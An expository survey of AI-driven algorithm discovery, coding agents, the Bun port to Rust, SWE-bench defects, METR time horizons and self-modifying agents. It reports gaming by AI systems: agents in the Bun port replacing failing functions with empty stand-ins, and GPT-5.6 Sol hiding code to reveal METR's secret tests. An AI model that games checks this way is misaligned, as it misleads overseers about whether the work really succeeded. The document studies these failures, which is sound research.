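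*Discovering state-of-the-art reinforcement learning algorithms* (Oh and colleagues, 2025) represented the learning rule as a neural network instead of searching over code. The network determines how a game-playing agent changes its behaviour and its predictions after each stretch of experience. Oh and colleagues trained it across many agents and environments to increase the reward that agents using it would earn. The resulting rule beat existing hand-designed ones on a standard set of 57 Atari games and did well on other benchmarks that were not used during discovery. However, the rule consists of a network's weights, so people cannot read it as they can read the three lines of Lion.

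### Is editing a training script discovery?

Andrej Karpathy's autoresearch (2026) lets a language model change anything in a script that trains a small language model for five minutes, from the learning rate to the architecture. This makes it harder to classify, because the search could discover a new algorithm comparable to the Lion optimizer or only tune numerical settings.

In *AI4AI-Bench*, Chi, Li and colleagues (2026) distinguish hyperparameters, which are numbers the training algorithm takes as given, from algorithmic changes, which rewrite the loss or the update. They conclude that autoresearch's edits behave like hyperparameter search and perform worse than classical hyperparameter search methods. Their evidence comes from Ferreira, Wobbe and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Beat Classical Hyperparameter Optimization Algorithms?*.

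Ferreira and colleagues extracted 14 hyperparameters from Karpathy's script and tuned them with two well-known methods, CMA-ES and TPE. CMA-ES keeps a bell-shaped probability distribution over the settings, draws candidates from it, and shifts and reshapes it towards the ones that score well. TPE separates good trials from the rest and tries settings that are common among the good ones but rare among the others. Each method had 24 hours of training time and three independent runs. The score is again bits per byte of text, so lower is better. The original script scored about 0.991.

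| Method | What it could change | Mean best score (standard deviation) | Trials that ran out of memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centaur with Claude Opus 4.6 | 14 settings | 0.9739 (0.0012) | 17% |
| TPE | 14 settings | 0.9768 (0.0019) | 11% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | The whole script | 0.9770 (0.0027) | 5% |
| CMA-ES | 14 settings | 0.9785 (0.0036) | 16% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | The whole script | 0.9814 (0.0046) | 12% |
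| Gemini 3.1 Pro | The whole script | 0.9826 (0.0004) | 3% |
| Random choice | 14 settings | 0.9873 (0.0021) | 56% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 14 settings | 0.9904 (0.0002) | 1% |

The best model, Opus 4.6, had a better average than CMA-ES and trailed TPE by 0.0002, less than a tenth of the standard deviation between its own runs. With three runs each, this is a tie rather than a loss. The two weaker models lost to both classical methods. Qwen did much worse when it could change only the 14 settings, which suggests that language models benefit from working on code.

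The scores tied, so the freedom to rewrite the whole script gave no measurable advantage over tuning 14 numbers on this task, although the edits may have been of different kinds. With such a small model and such short runs, there may have been little else to find. The classical methods also had help, because someone had already written a good script with its main settings clearly labelled, and Ferreira and colleagues chose the range for each one. Neither CMA-ES nor TPE could have replaced the slow attention code, as an agent did in the experiments by Ning and colleagues, because that change was not among the settings they could tune.

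The best result came from Centaur, a hybrid in which CMA-ES makes most of the proposals. In about 30% of trials, a language model receives the current state of CMA-ES and may override its suggestion. In one case, CMA-ES proposed processing 61 text sequences at a time, and the model changed this to 64, a power of two that suits the hardware. It also chose a form of attention that uses less memory. In the one run for which Ferreira and colleagues give a breakdown, the model proposed 32% of the trials but produced only 25% of the improvements. Its proposals may still have helped indirectly, since CMA-ES learns from every trial. When the model made 80% of the proposals, the results were worse than with CMA-ES alone.

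### What the edits do

In *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?*, Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026) examined the edits that program search systems make. They recorded 121 runs of four such systems, not including AlphaEvolve, on six mathematical problems and ten programming contest problems. Each run lasted 100 rounds. A language model sorted every edit into one or more of nine types, and its labels agreed well overall with those of a person who independently labelled 200 of the edits.

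Hyperparameter tuning was the most common type of edit, but other types were more likely to help. The odds of a better score were 1.55 times as high for edits that changed the program's architecture and 1.61 times as high for edits that made it more efficient. Edits that added an outside library had the highest ratio, 3.58, but there were only 104 of them. They were also the only type on which the model and the person did not agree well.

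The searches also repeated earlier work. In a typical run, about 30% of the lines the model added were identical to lines it had deleted earlier in the same lineage, usually about five rounds before. This share grew during 118 of the 121 runs. Listing past deletions in the prompt might therefore save some of the budget.

The most telling test separates a program's structure s from the numbers x in it. Pelleriti and colleagues took programs from the middle of a run, froze their structure and tuned only the numbers with a standard optimisation method, which had 24 attempts. They define the tuning gap as

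Δ = (best score of the full search) − (best score of s after tuning x).

A large positive gap would mean that the rest of the search had found better structures. For 13 of the 15 programs they compared, the gap was zero or negative, so two dozen rounds of tuning did at least as well as the rest of the search. In the most extreme case, the full search reached 0.521 on a geometry problem, while tuning a program from the middle of the same run reached 0.886.

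The tuning still started from structures that the searches had produced. The result therefore suggests using language models to look for new structures early on, then setting the numbers with a method that needs less compute. This may not apply to AlphaEvolve's longer searches, in which the matrix multiplication program, for instance, gained several new loss terms that tuning the original could not have added.

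### Whether discovery has become faster

If program search works as well as its best results suggest, public records should show algorithms improving faster than before. In August 2026, METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, looked for such a change in *How much has discovery accelerated?* It gathered histories of seven kinds of optimisation, including the time needed to train a small language model (nanoGPT), the strength of the chess program Stockfish on fixed hardware, and the best theoretical bound on the number of operations needed to multiply very large matrices.

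None of the seven showed a clear acceleration. The nanoGPT contest has accepted five contributions credited to AI, which account for a fairly small share of the progress. An AI system holds the latest acknowledged speed record for training on the CIFAR-10 images. In Stockfish, only one change credits a language model, and it made the program 0.6% faster. The number of operations needed to multiply two n-by-n matrices is known to grow no faster than n^2.3713, and humans proved every step towards that bound. AlphaEvolve's 48-multiplication method, applied repeatedly, gives only n^2.79, a little better than Strassen's n^2.81.

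By contrast, METR found that discoveries of security flaws rose sharply. The developers of cURL, a widely used tool for transferring data, disclosed 9 flaws in 2025 and 36 in the first half of 2026. Both kinds of search allow automatic checking, so the lack of an evaluator cannot easily explain the difference. METR suggests that people may have spent far more on looking for flaws than on optimisation, or that optimisation may be harder for language models.

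The seven histories are only limited evidence against an acceleration. One of them tracks a contest to compress a fixed copy of Wikipedia, whose record has not changed since October 2023, and the figures for the commercial solver Gurobi stop at 2025. AI agents collected the data, and METR warns that the data probably still contain mistakes. Most importantly, companies may not publish their best discoveries. Google did publish its scheduling rule and the gain in its Gemini kernel, but neither would appear in any of the seven histories.

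## How a software-engineering agent works

AlphaEvolve starts from a working program and an evaluator that a person supplies. A software-engineering agent can start from a repository and a request in ordinary language, such as a bug report. It then has to work out which code to change and how to check the result.

A software-engineering agent writes code, puts it in the right files, runs it, and reads any error messages. It delivers a patch, which is a set of changes to the repository's files. A chat assistant returns a snippet, and the user has to paste it into the right file, run it, and copy any error message back into the chat. Code completion suggests the next few lines as a programmer types.

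### How text becomes action

A language model only produces text, so the harness has to turn that text into actions. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) explains how OpenAI's agent Codex does this. The model's reply contains either a final message to the user or a tool call, which is a request to run a particular tool with given inputs. After a tool call, the harness runs the tool, appends the output to the prompt and sends the whole prompt back to the model. This repeats until the model replies without a tool call.

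The prompt therefore grows with every step. If each step adds k tokens (pieces of words), then over n steps the harness sends a total of

k(1 + 2 + … + n) = kn(n + 1)/2.

If an agent takes 100 steps that each add 1,000 tokens, and resends the full history at every step, the model receives about 5 million tokens, of which only 100,000 are new. Caching avoids most of the repeated computation, but only if the start of the prompt stays exactly the same. An early version of Codex sometimes listed its tools in a different order, which caused cache misses. The prompt must also fit in the context window, the maximum number of tokens a model can handle in one call.

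### One bug, step by step

*SWE-agent* (Yang, Jimenez and colleagues, 2024) introduces an agent whose commands suit a language model better than those of an ordinary Linux shell. One of the agent's edits was to sympy, a Python library for algebra. Sympy's code labelled an equation as a sum of equal even powers if its degree was above three and its coefficients were all 1, without checking that the powers were equal. A solver that relied on this label could treat x⁴ + y² = 17 as x⁴ + y⁴ = 17 and return x = 1, y = 2, for which x⁴ + y² is 5, not 17.

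The table follows a bug report about this equation. The report and the failed first edit are invented, but the file, the commands and the aim of the edit come from SWE-agent.

| Step | What the model sees and does | What the harness does |
|---|---|---|
| Read the issue | Sees the bug report, its instructions and a list of commands | Puts a copy of the repository in a sandbox, an isolated environment, and builds the prompt |
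| Reproduce the fault | Writes a short script that solves the equation, and sees the wrong answer | Runs the script and returns its output |
| Find the code | Searches for "diophantine", the term for equations in whole numbers, and opens a file of that name | Lists up to 50 matches, or asks for a narrower search; shows at most 100 of the file's 3,093 lines at a time |
| Edit | Replaces lines 404 to 407 so that the label also requires equal powers | Rejects the edit if it contains a syntax error; otherwise shows the new lines |
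| Test | Sees an error message, because the new check looked for a power in the constant 17 | Runs the script again and returns the error |
| Revise | Limits the check to terms that are powers, then runs the script and the existing tests | Applies the edit and returns the test results |
| Submit | Gives the submit command | Saves the changes as a patch |

The syntax check could not catch the faulty first edit, because it was valid Python that failed only when run. To save space in the context window, the harness shortens all but the last five outputs to a single line each. This removes outdated views of files the model has since changed.

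Yang and colleagues tested the interface with GPT-4 Turbo on 300 real bug reports. The agent solved 54 with the full interface, 33 with only the Linux shell, and 31 with the full interface minus its edit command. With a search tool that showed matches one at a time, it solved 36, fewer than the 47 it solved with no search tool, because the model tended to look through every match. Removing the syntax check reduced the number solved by nine, though chance could explain much of that difference.

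The models of the time had difficulty editing code. In a larger test, more than half of the runs included at least one failed edit. But in about half of the unsuccessful runs on the 300 bugs, the main problem was that the finished code did not fix the bug or fixed it too narrowly.

### Devin and Agentless

SWE-agent appeared two months after Devin, which the start-up Cognition launched in March 2024. *Introducing Devin, the first AI software engineer* (Wu, 2024) describes Devin as having a shell, a code editor and a web browser inside a sandbox. The announcement relied mainly on demonstrations and one benchmark score, and left the technical details for a later report.

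Both systems let the model choose each action. In *Agentless*, Xia, Deng and colleagues (2024) questioned whether this was necessary. They argued that agents could take 30 or 40 turns over one bug, that models were bad at ignoring misleading feedback, and that one wrong step could affect all the later ones. Their system, also called Agentless, follows a fixed sequence of steps, so the model never decides what to do next.

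For the sympy bug, Agentless would show the model the names of the repository's files and ask which ones looked suspicious. It would add files whose text resembled the bug report, then narrow the search to functions and finally to lines. The model would write several possible patches, along with tests meant to reproduce the fault. Agentless would run these tests and the project's existing ones, rank the patches and submit the top-ranked one.

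Agentless solved 32% of the same 300 bugs, a higher share than any open-source agent at the time, at a cost of $0.70 per bug. A well-designed sequence could therefore replace much of the model's decision-making, at least for bug fixes in 2024, but it only suits tasks that fit its stages.

### Codex and Claude Code

Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code, two of the agents in use in 2026, let the model choose its next action. Their makers' documentation explains how they work but gives little evidence of how much each feature helps.

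Before the user's first request, Codex adds a message telling the model which folders it can change, whether it has network access and when to ask for permission. Bolin notes that the sandbox covers only Codex's own shell, so tools users connect from elsewhere need their own safeguards.

When a conversation nears the limit of the context window, both agents replace it with a shorter version, a step called compaction. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* warns that this can lose detailed instructions from early in the conversation. It advises users to put lasting rules in a project file that the harness loads in every session.

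Claude Code can also save its own notes about a project or a user's preferences. At the start of each session, the harness loads the first 200 lines or 25 kilobytes of these notes, whichever comes first. Without such notes, an agent may use a failed test to fix one patch but carry nothing over to later tasks, as Zhou and colleagues point out in their survey of coding agents.

Claude Code can save space in its main context window by giving a subagent a separate job, such as finding every place in a large repository that uses a certain function. The search results stay in the subagent's own context window, and the subagent returns a summary to the main conversation.

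Claude Code saves a copy of each file before editing it, so the user can undo the edit. It cannot undo changes to remote systems such as databases. In the default mode of recent versions, a classifier reviews most actions and blocks those it labels as risky. Users can instead have Claude Code ask them before every file edit and shell command.

### Porting Bun to Rust

Bun is a program that runs and packages JavaScript code. Its creator, Jarred Sumner, wrote it in Zig, a language in which programmers manage memory themselves, and memory leaks and crashes kept recurring. In May 2026, Sumner used Claude Code to translate all 535,496 lines of Zig in 11 days into Rust, whose compiler rejects many of the mistakes that cause these problems.

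*Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) is the main source for what happened, and Sumner has a stake in the result. He works at Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025, and he used a pre-release version of the company's model Claude Fable 5. The developer Simon Willison (2026) provides some outside confirmation that the new version is in use. He found the names of 563 Rust source files inside his installed copy of Claude Code, which runs on Bun.

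Sumner ran about 50 workflows, each a scripted loop for one part of the job. At the peak, four workflows ran at once with 16 copies of Claude each, for a total of about 64 agents. In a typical loop, one agent wrote code, two reviewed it and a fourth applied the corrections. The reviewers saw only the changes, not the writer's reasoning, and were told to assume the code was wrong. In one case, they caught code that the compiler had accepted but that would have freed a block of memory while another library was still using it.

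Sumner and Claude first spent three hours discussing and deciding how to express Zig's patterns in Rust, and Claude turned the result into a guide for the other agents. After a trial on three files, the agents translated all 1,448. None of the new code worked at first, and sorting out the dependencies between its parts revealed about 16,000 compiler errors. The workflows divided these errors among the agents, then did the same with failing tests. Within two days of the first run on Bun's automated test servers, the number of failing test files fell from 972 to 23.

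Sumner made the main decisions, which were to use Rust, translate everything at once and keep the new code close to the old. After that, he mostly watched the output and changed the workflows when something went wrong. About two minutes into the full translation, agents started interfering with each other's work through Git, the system that tracks changes to the code, so he changed the workflow to forbid the commands responsible.

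Later, when Sumner asked for code that compiled, agents replaced functions that caused errors with empty stand-ins. This was reward hacking, since it removed the errors without producing a working program. The agents also wrote long comments to justify their workarounds. Sumner told the reviewers to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph of explanation, and both problems stopped within hours. Before merging the new code, he read much of it himself and checked that the tests were really running.

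The port would have cost about $165,000 at Anthropic's public prices, or 31 cents per line of Zig. Cached text made up 92% of the input tokens, so caching greatly reduced the cost. Sumner estimates that three engineers who knew the code well would have needed about a year, though nobody has tested this.

The task suited agents unusually well. The old program showed exactly what the new one should do, and Bun's tests were in TypeScript, so they could check either version. Willison calls this crucial to the rewrite. On Linux, the tests made almost 1.4 million checks. A new feature usually has far fewer tests and no old version to copy.

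Even these tests missed some faults, and Sumner lists 19 known regressions, all since fixed. In one, a line of code both checked a condition and updated a list of files. Zig always ran the whole line, but Rust removes such checks from release builds, so the update disappeared too. The feature therefore worked during development but failed in the released program.

The new version of Bun made Claude Code start 10% faster on Linux, so Claude agents improved software that Claude agents run on. This falls short of recursive self-improvement.

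### Engineering and judgement in model development

Much of the work of building a model is ordinary software engineering. At its launch, for example, Devin was given a link to a research repository and set up fine-tuning for a language model. Other parts of the work depend on a researcher's judgement about what is worth trying.

| Part of the work | What an agent can build | How to check it | What needs judgement |
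|---|---|---|---|
| Data pipeline | Code that collects, filters and deduplicates text | Run it on a small sample with known duplicates | Which data will help the model |
| Training loop | Code that spreads training over many chips and saves progress | Stop a run, restart it and compare it with an uninterrupted run | Which changes deserve a large run |
| Kernels | Faster versions of common calculations | Compare speed and output with a slower, trusted version | Whether the possible saving justifies the effort |
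| Evaluation code | Code that asks a model questions and marks its answers | Mark answers whose scores are already known | Which abilities to measure, and whether the questions measure them |

The engineering tasks suit agents because a computer can run most of the checks. But the checks are usually weaker than Bun's, since machine-learning code can be wrong and still run without errors. For example, if evaluation questions get into the training data by mistake, the training script runs normally and the evaluation score goes up.

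In the image-classifier example from the first section, the loop discarded softer labels over a gap of 0.1 points, which was well within chance variation. An agent can easily make the edit and run the script, but someone still has to judge whether to drop the idea, try it on a larger network or repeat the run. That decision depends on how much compute the runs take and how promising the idea seems, and no test can determine it in advance.

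When trials take little time and compute, agents can make up for poor judgement by trying many ideas, as Ning and colleagues' agents did. A company cannot work this way with training runs that occupy thousands of chips for weeks, so it has to choose carefully which few to run.

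## Benchmarks on ordinary software repositories

The Bun port was a single project with an unusually thorough set of tests. To compare agents across many projects, researchers use benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks scored the same way. The best-known benchmark for software-engineering agents is SWE-bench. Its tasks come from the history of public code on GitHub, a site where programmers store and discuss their projects.

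### How a GitHub issue becomes a test

On GitHub, users report bugs and ask for features in posts called issues. A programmer can respond with a pull request, which proposes changes to the code, and the project's maintainers decide whether to merge it into the main version. Many pull requests also add tests that check the fix.

In *SWE-bench*, Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) turned pull requests into tasks for language models. They collected about 90,000 pull requests from 12 popular Python projects and kept those that maintainers had merged, that resolved an issue and that changed the test files. They then ran the new tests on the code before and after each fix and dropped any pull request where no test went from failing to passing, which left 2,294 tasks.

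For each task, the model receives the text of the issue and the repository as it stood before the fix. It has to produce a patch without seeing the tests. The scoring program applies the patch and runs two groups of tests:

- **Fail-to-pass tests (F)** fail on the old code and pass after the human fix, so they check whether the patch resolves the issue.
- **Pass-to-pass tests (P)** pass both before and after the human fix, so they check whether the patch has broken something else.

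A patch gets no partial credit:

resolved = 1 if every test in F and P passes, and 0 otherwise.

The model's score is the percentage of tasks it resolves. On average, an issue is 195 words long, the repository contains 438,000 lines of code, and the human fix changes 33 lines. The median task has 51 tests for existing behaviour, but about 60% of tasks have only one fail-to-pass test, so the fix itself can be lightly tested.

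### Right patches that fail, and wrong ones that pass

One task comes from sympy, the algebra library in the earlier example. Its function `nthroot_mod` solves equations of the form xⁿ = a modulo p, which means finding whole numbers x for which xⁿ and a leave the same remainder when divided by p. If p divides a, x = 0 is a solution, but the function did not return it. In the issue's example, the equation is x⁵ = 289 modulo 17, and 0 is a solution because 289 = 17 × 17.

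OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a task in which the model sees only one issue, but the tests cover all three that the original pull request resolved. To fix the issue it sees, a model can add a check that returns 0 whenever *p* is a prime number that divides *a*, because 0 is then the only solution modulo *p*. In OpenAI's runs, models often made the fix described in the issue but failed the tests for the other two.

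Narrower tests would create the opposite problem by letting an incorrect patch pass. Suppose the tests covered only the reported issue, and a model's patch returned only 0 whenever p divides a, whether or not p is prime. The patch would pass, but x³ = 8 modulo 8 has the solutions 0, 2, 4 and 6, and the patch would miss the last three. The old function did not support composite p, so the patch would silently return wrong answers for inputs that were previously unsupported.

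Tests can also depend on arbitrary choices by the original programmer. In a task from pylint, a tool that checks Python code, the tests import a helper function called `get_annotation`, a name that does not appear in the issue. A patch that solves the problem with a differently named function fails before any test runs.

### From 2% to two abandoned benchmarks

In 2023, the best model that Jimenez and colleagues tested, Anthropic's Claude 2, resolved 1.96% of the tasks. A keyword search chose which files the model saw, and the model had to write the whole patch in one reply without running anything, rather than working as an agent. At one of the context sizes they tried, there were almost half of the tasks in which the search found none of the files that the human fix changed. When the researchers supplied the right files, Claude 2 resolved 4.8%.

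Agents raised the scores quickly. In 2024, Agentless reached 32% on SWE-bench Lite, a subset of 300 more self-contained bugs. In August of that year, OpenAI published SWE-bench Verified, a subset of 500 tasks that expert engineers judged fair after reviewing 1,699. The best score on Verified had reached 80.9% by February 2026, but it had risen only six points in the previous six months. The rise from 1.96% came from better harnesses and a cleaner set of tasks as well as better models.

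OpenAI then examined whether the remaining failures were due to the models. It audited the 138 tasks that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, with at least six engineers reviewing each. The audit found serious defects in 59.4% of these tasks. In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests required specific implementation details, as in the pylint task. In 18.8%, they checked behaviour that the issue did not describe, as in the sympy task. The other defective tasks had different faults.

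Those defective tasks number about 82, or 16.4% of the full benchmark. If no model could pass them, the highest possible score would be 83.6%, less than three points above the best score at the time. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, had estimated that 5% to 10% of the tasks were flawed. OpenAI's count is higher even though it covers only the tasks that were hard for o3.

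However, models can pass some of the defective tasks because they have seen the answers. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. One required a parameter called `edit_only`, which the issue did not ask for, and the model's reasoning referred to the later version of the software that had introduced it. OpenAI also had GPT-5 question three models about the tasks for up to 15 turns each. Each model reproduced the human fix or details of the issue word for word on some tasks. GPT-5 had the answers and could have given them away, so a second model checked the clearest cases for leaks. OpenAI does not estimate how many points of a typical score come from memory.

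OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended SWE-Bench Pro, which has longer and more realistic tasks. In July 2026, OpenAI withdrew that recommendation in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*.

| | SWE-bench Verified | SWE-Bench Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 500 | 731 in the public part |
| Tasks that OpenAI audited | 138 that o3 did not solve consistently | 286 that an automatic filter flagged |
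| Defective tasks | About 82 (16.4% of all tasks) | 200 according to agents and a researcher (27.4%); 249 according to engineers (34.1%) |
| Best score at the time | 80.9% | 80.3%, up from 23.3% eight months earlier |

The best score on SWE-Bench Pro is too high for all the defective tasks to be impossible. A model that failed the 200 tasks in the lower count and passed all the others would score 72.6%. The best model scored 80.3%, so it must have passed at least 56 of the 200. Some of these have tests that let incomplete fixes pass, but the reviewing agents put only about 30 tasks in that category. On the others, the model presumably guessed or remembered the hidden requirement. OpenAI found some signs of memorised answers on SWE-Bench Pro, though fewer than on Verified.

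### Would maintainers merge the patches?

A project may reject a patch that passes every test. In March 2026, METR published a study in which four maintainers reviewed 296 AI-written patches for 95 SWE-bench Verified tasks. The maintainers came from three of the benchmark's 12 projects, and the patches came from five models, the newest being Claude Sonnet 4.5. Of these patches, 265 had passed the tests and 31 had failed. The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written patches that the projects had originally merged, and METR did not tell them which patches people had written.

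The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human patches, so many rejections depend on the reviewer or on changing standards. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 0.68, which turns a rate of 34% into an adjusted score of 50%. Even after this adjustment, the models scored on average 24 points lower with the maintainers than with the tests, compared with 35 points lower before it. METR concludes that maintainers would not merge roughly half of the patches that pass the tests.

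Some of the rejected patches were only untidy or did not follow the project's conventions. Others did not fix the reported problem or broke other code, faults that the tests had missed. From Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude Opus 4, the share of acceptable patches hardly rose, but many patches that would previously have failed the tests now passed them and were rejected only for code quality.

The agents had one attempt each, whereas a human programmer usually revises a pull request after comments. METR thinks that better prompts or a round of feedback could fix many of the problems. However, METR also made the review easier by telling the maintainers to overlook missing tests, which they would normally require. It is unclear whether the gap between test scores and maintainer scores is growing. Maintainer scores improved 9.6 points a year more slowly than test scores, with a standard error of 5.5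 points. Among only the models that were the best at their release, the difference was 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1.

The 31 patches that had failed the tests covered 27 issues, and METR's maintainers found a valid patch for only one of those issues. This result need not contradict OpenAI's audit, which examined whether the tests could fail a correct patch, because a model can easily write a wrong patch for a task whose tests are also faulty. METR's sample was also small and included no tasks from sympy or pylint.

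### Longer projects and changing requirements

After its second audit, OpenAI called for benchmarks that experienced developers write specifically to test models. SWE-rebench adds recent tasks, which a model is less likely to have seen in training. Other benchmarks have moved away from single bug fixes. Terminal-Bench uses command-line tasks, SWE-EVO sets longer tasks on existing projects, and SlopCodeBench measures how code quality declines as an agent keeps extending its own work.

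*Benchmarking Coding Agents under Evolving Requirements* (Feng, Wu et al., 2026) introduces FeatureLoop, which tests what happens when users change or add to their requests. It has 61 tasks from 34 repositories in five main programming languages. Each task starts from public issues and has two to eight stages. In a task based on the drawing program Excalidraw, for example, the user first asks for a menu that creates connected shapes. Once that works, the user asks for the connecting lines to follow when someone drags a shape. If a line stays where it was, the user reports the fault.

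An implementation passes stage i only if everything requested so far works:

Cᵢ = b × (the product of Z_g over every requirement g in Qᵢ)

Here Qᵢ contains all the requirements up to stage i. Z_g is 1 if requirement g passes its checks and 0 if not, and b is 1 only if the behaviour that worked before the task still works. A perfect connecting line therefore gets no credit if the menu no longer creates shapes.

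To make the checks less arbitrary than those in SWE-bench, one author derived the tests from a written specification, and another wrote the reference solution separately. Feng and colleagues also ran the tests on later versions of each project and dropped tasks that the project had since completed, because a model might have seen the solution.

The evaluation covered 12 models, all with Claude Code as the harness, in three set-ups. In the first, the user gives all the requirements at once. In the second, the user adds them in stages. In the third, the user also reports faults, up to twice per stage. The final requirements and tests are the same in all three.

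| Model | All at once | In stages | In stages, with fault reports | Fault reports per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 59.0% | 68.9% | 72.1% | 2.00 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 52.5% | 62.3% | 70.5% | 1.89 |
| Kimi K3 | 39.3% | 54.1% | 70.5% | 1.87 |
| Grok 4.6 | 27.9% | 37.7% | 63.9% | 2.82 |
| Hy3 | 21.3% | 32.8% | 36.1% | 4.03 |
| All 12 models | 40.3% | 51.6% | 64.1% | 2.35 |

GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model, has a smaller lead over Kimi K3 when the user gives more help. It is almost 20 points ahead when working from a full specification, but with fault reports it completes 44 of the 61 tasks and Kimi K3 completes 43. Models may do better when they work in stages partly because each new message starts another round of work on the code.

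When a stage failed after the agent's first response, two rounds of fault reports led to a fully correct result in only 15.4% of cases. About a fifth of the repairs that fixed one requirement left another unmet. Agents also broke working features. When Feng and colleagues later rechecked requirements that had passed, 11.4% failed.

These figures suggest that an agent can need much more supervision than its final score implies. A program generated the fault reports, however, and a person who explained the problem differently might get better or worse repairs. Feng and colleagues used Anthropic's harness but did not test any of its models.

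### METR's time horizons

The percentage of tasks that a model solves depends heavily on how hard the tasks are. METR tries to put models on a common scale by measuring the difficulty of a task by how long it takes a skilled person. It records how often a model succeeds at each task and fits a curve in which success becomes less likely as human time increases. The curve can be written as

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)ᵏ),

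where t is the time a person needs and k sets how quickly success declines. The constant h is the model's 50% time horizon, the length of task at which it succeeds half the time. If h is 12 hours and k is 1, the model succeeds at 80% of three-hour tasks but only 20% of 48-hour tasks. The horizon refers to human working time, and an agent may finish the same task much faster.

Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, gives METR's time horizon estimates as 4 minutes for GPT-4, released in March 2023, 3 hours for GPT-5 in August 2025 and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. The last figure is very uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. To estimate a model's time horizon, METR needs some tasks that the model fails as well as some that it solves, and Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest ones available. Cotra (2026), who works at METR,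 adds in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that there are few very long tasks and that METR has often had to guess how long people would need for them.

METR had already tried to fix the shortage in January 2026, when it increased the number of tasks that take people eight hours or more from 14 to 31. In its progress report for February, METR nevertheless described the larger set as nearly saturated. For an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, METR could say only that the time horizon was at least 16 hours. According to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, only five of the 228 tasks were that long.

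Cheating made the next estimate even less certain. In June 2026, METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol and detected more cheating than with any other public model it had tested in the same harness. In one task, the model hid code in its trial submissions that revealed the secret tests. The estimated horizon is 11.3 hours if METR counts cheating attempts as failures, 71 hours (with an interval from 13 to 11,400 hours) if it discards them, and over 270 hours if it counts them as successes. METR considers none of these figures reliable.

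*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presents a new set of tasks that METR released in November 2026. The set includes much longer and more open-ended tasks (Newsroom America, *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report by The Information that GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that time horizons double every 3.6 months. The old tasks could no longer measure the best models, but the new ones apparently can for now. METR still has to estimate how long people would take to finish the longest tasks, so the new horizons share one of the problems that Cotra describes.

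The new set also tests judgement. In one task, models had to design evaluations of AI systems, and METR's staff found none of the results useful.

### Why high scores may not carry over to AI research

METR's main tasks leave out much of what makes real work difficult. Witkin objects in *Against the METR graph* that a computer can score all of them automatically, none requires coordination with other agents, and few limit the resources available. METR acknowledged these differences when it introduced the measure. They make it risky to read a one-week horizon as the ability to do a week of an employee's work, though they do not make the trend meaningless.

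Figures from OpenAI suggest that the difference is large. *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that by October the company's agents could complete 46% of its own research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. If success falls as tasks get longer, the 50% horizon on this work would be no more than a few hours, perhaps a tenth of the working week reported for GPT-6 Astra. This ratio is only a rough guide, because the two measures use different tasks and different criteria for success. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* uses data of this kind to argue that forecasts based on METR's chart greatly overstate what agents can do inside companies.

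Agents' success also depends on the kind of work. OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of those that involved writing code to run finished models for users. The latter tasks are software engineering, but the success rate is far below the scores of about 80% on SWE-bench Verified and SWE-Bench Pro. An agent that scores well on those benchmarks can probably save time on well-specified engineering work but may still contribute little to a better training method. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes an experiment in which agents could spend up to $10,000 per run on speeding up an already highly optimised training script. The best two made it only about 1% and 1.5% faster.

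A high score also does not show that an agent has improved itself, because the agent may carry nothing over to its next task. To test for self-improvement, Zhou and colleagues recommend running the updated agent and a frozen copy of the old one on held-out tasks under matched conditions. They also recommend reporting any gains, anything that got worse, and the resources the update used.

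## Agents that rewrite their own code

An agent's harness is ordinary code, so a software-engineering agent can edit it like any other repository. Self-modification of the harness is a lasting change that an agent makes to its own prompts, tools, memory or control logic. The agent A = (θ, Σ) keeps its weights θ fixed, replaces its scaffold Σ with a new version Σ′, and runs on Σ′ from then on. Automated Design of Agentic Systems came close to this, but its meta agent programmed other agents and never changed itself.

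An agent that rewrites its own code needs a rule for deciding which edits to keep. For instance, a bad edit to its file-editing tool could leave it unable to make further edits, even to repair the tool.

### From proof to testing

The strictest possible rule is to demand a proof. Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, described a program whose initial code has one part that acts in the world and another that searches for proofs. The code also contains axioms that describe the machine's hardware, its own initial program, what it knows about its environment, and its utility function. A typical utility function is the total reward that the machine can expect from now until the end of its life at time T:

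u = E[r(now) + … + r(T)]

The proof searcher generates candidate rewrites, each with an attempted proof. The machine carries out a rewrite only after it has proved that

u(rewrite now) > u(keep the current code).

The rewrite may replace any part of the program, including the proof searcher. The rule also stops the machine from settling for a small gain too early. If the machine keeps its current code, it goes on searching, so the value of keeping that code already includes the value of any better rewrite it might find later. Schmidhuber concludes that every rewrite the machine makes is the best available, given its axioms and resources.

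The machine must ignore any improvement whose benefit it cannot prove. Kurt Gödel showed that any consistent set of axioms rich enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable, so even unlimited computing power would not remove this restriction. A real machine would also miss improvements whose proofs are too long to find.

For agents built on language models, the difficulty starts earlier, because nobody has axioms that predict how a new tool will affect a model's behaviour. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a tool for running tests, which may help an agent in one set-up and confuse it in another. Later systems therefore run the rewritten agent on a set of tasks and check its score. This is practical, but the score measures performance only on those tasks, and a useless edit can pass by luck.

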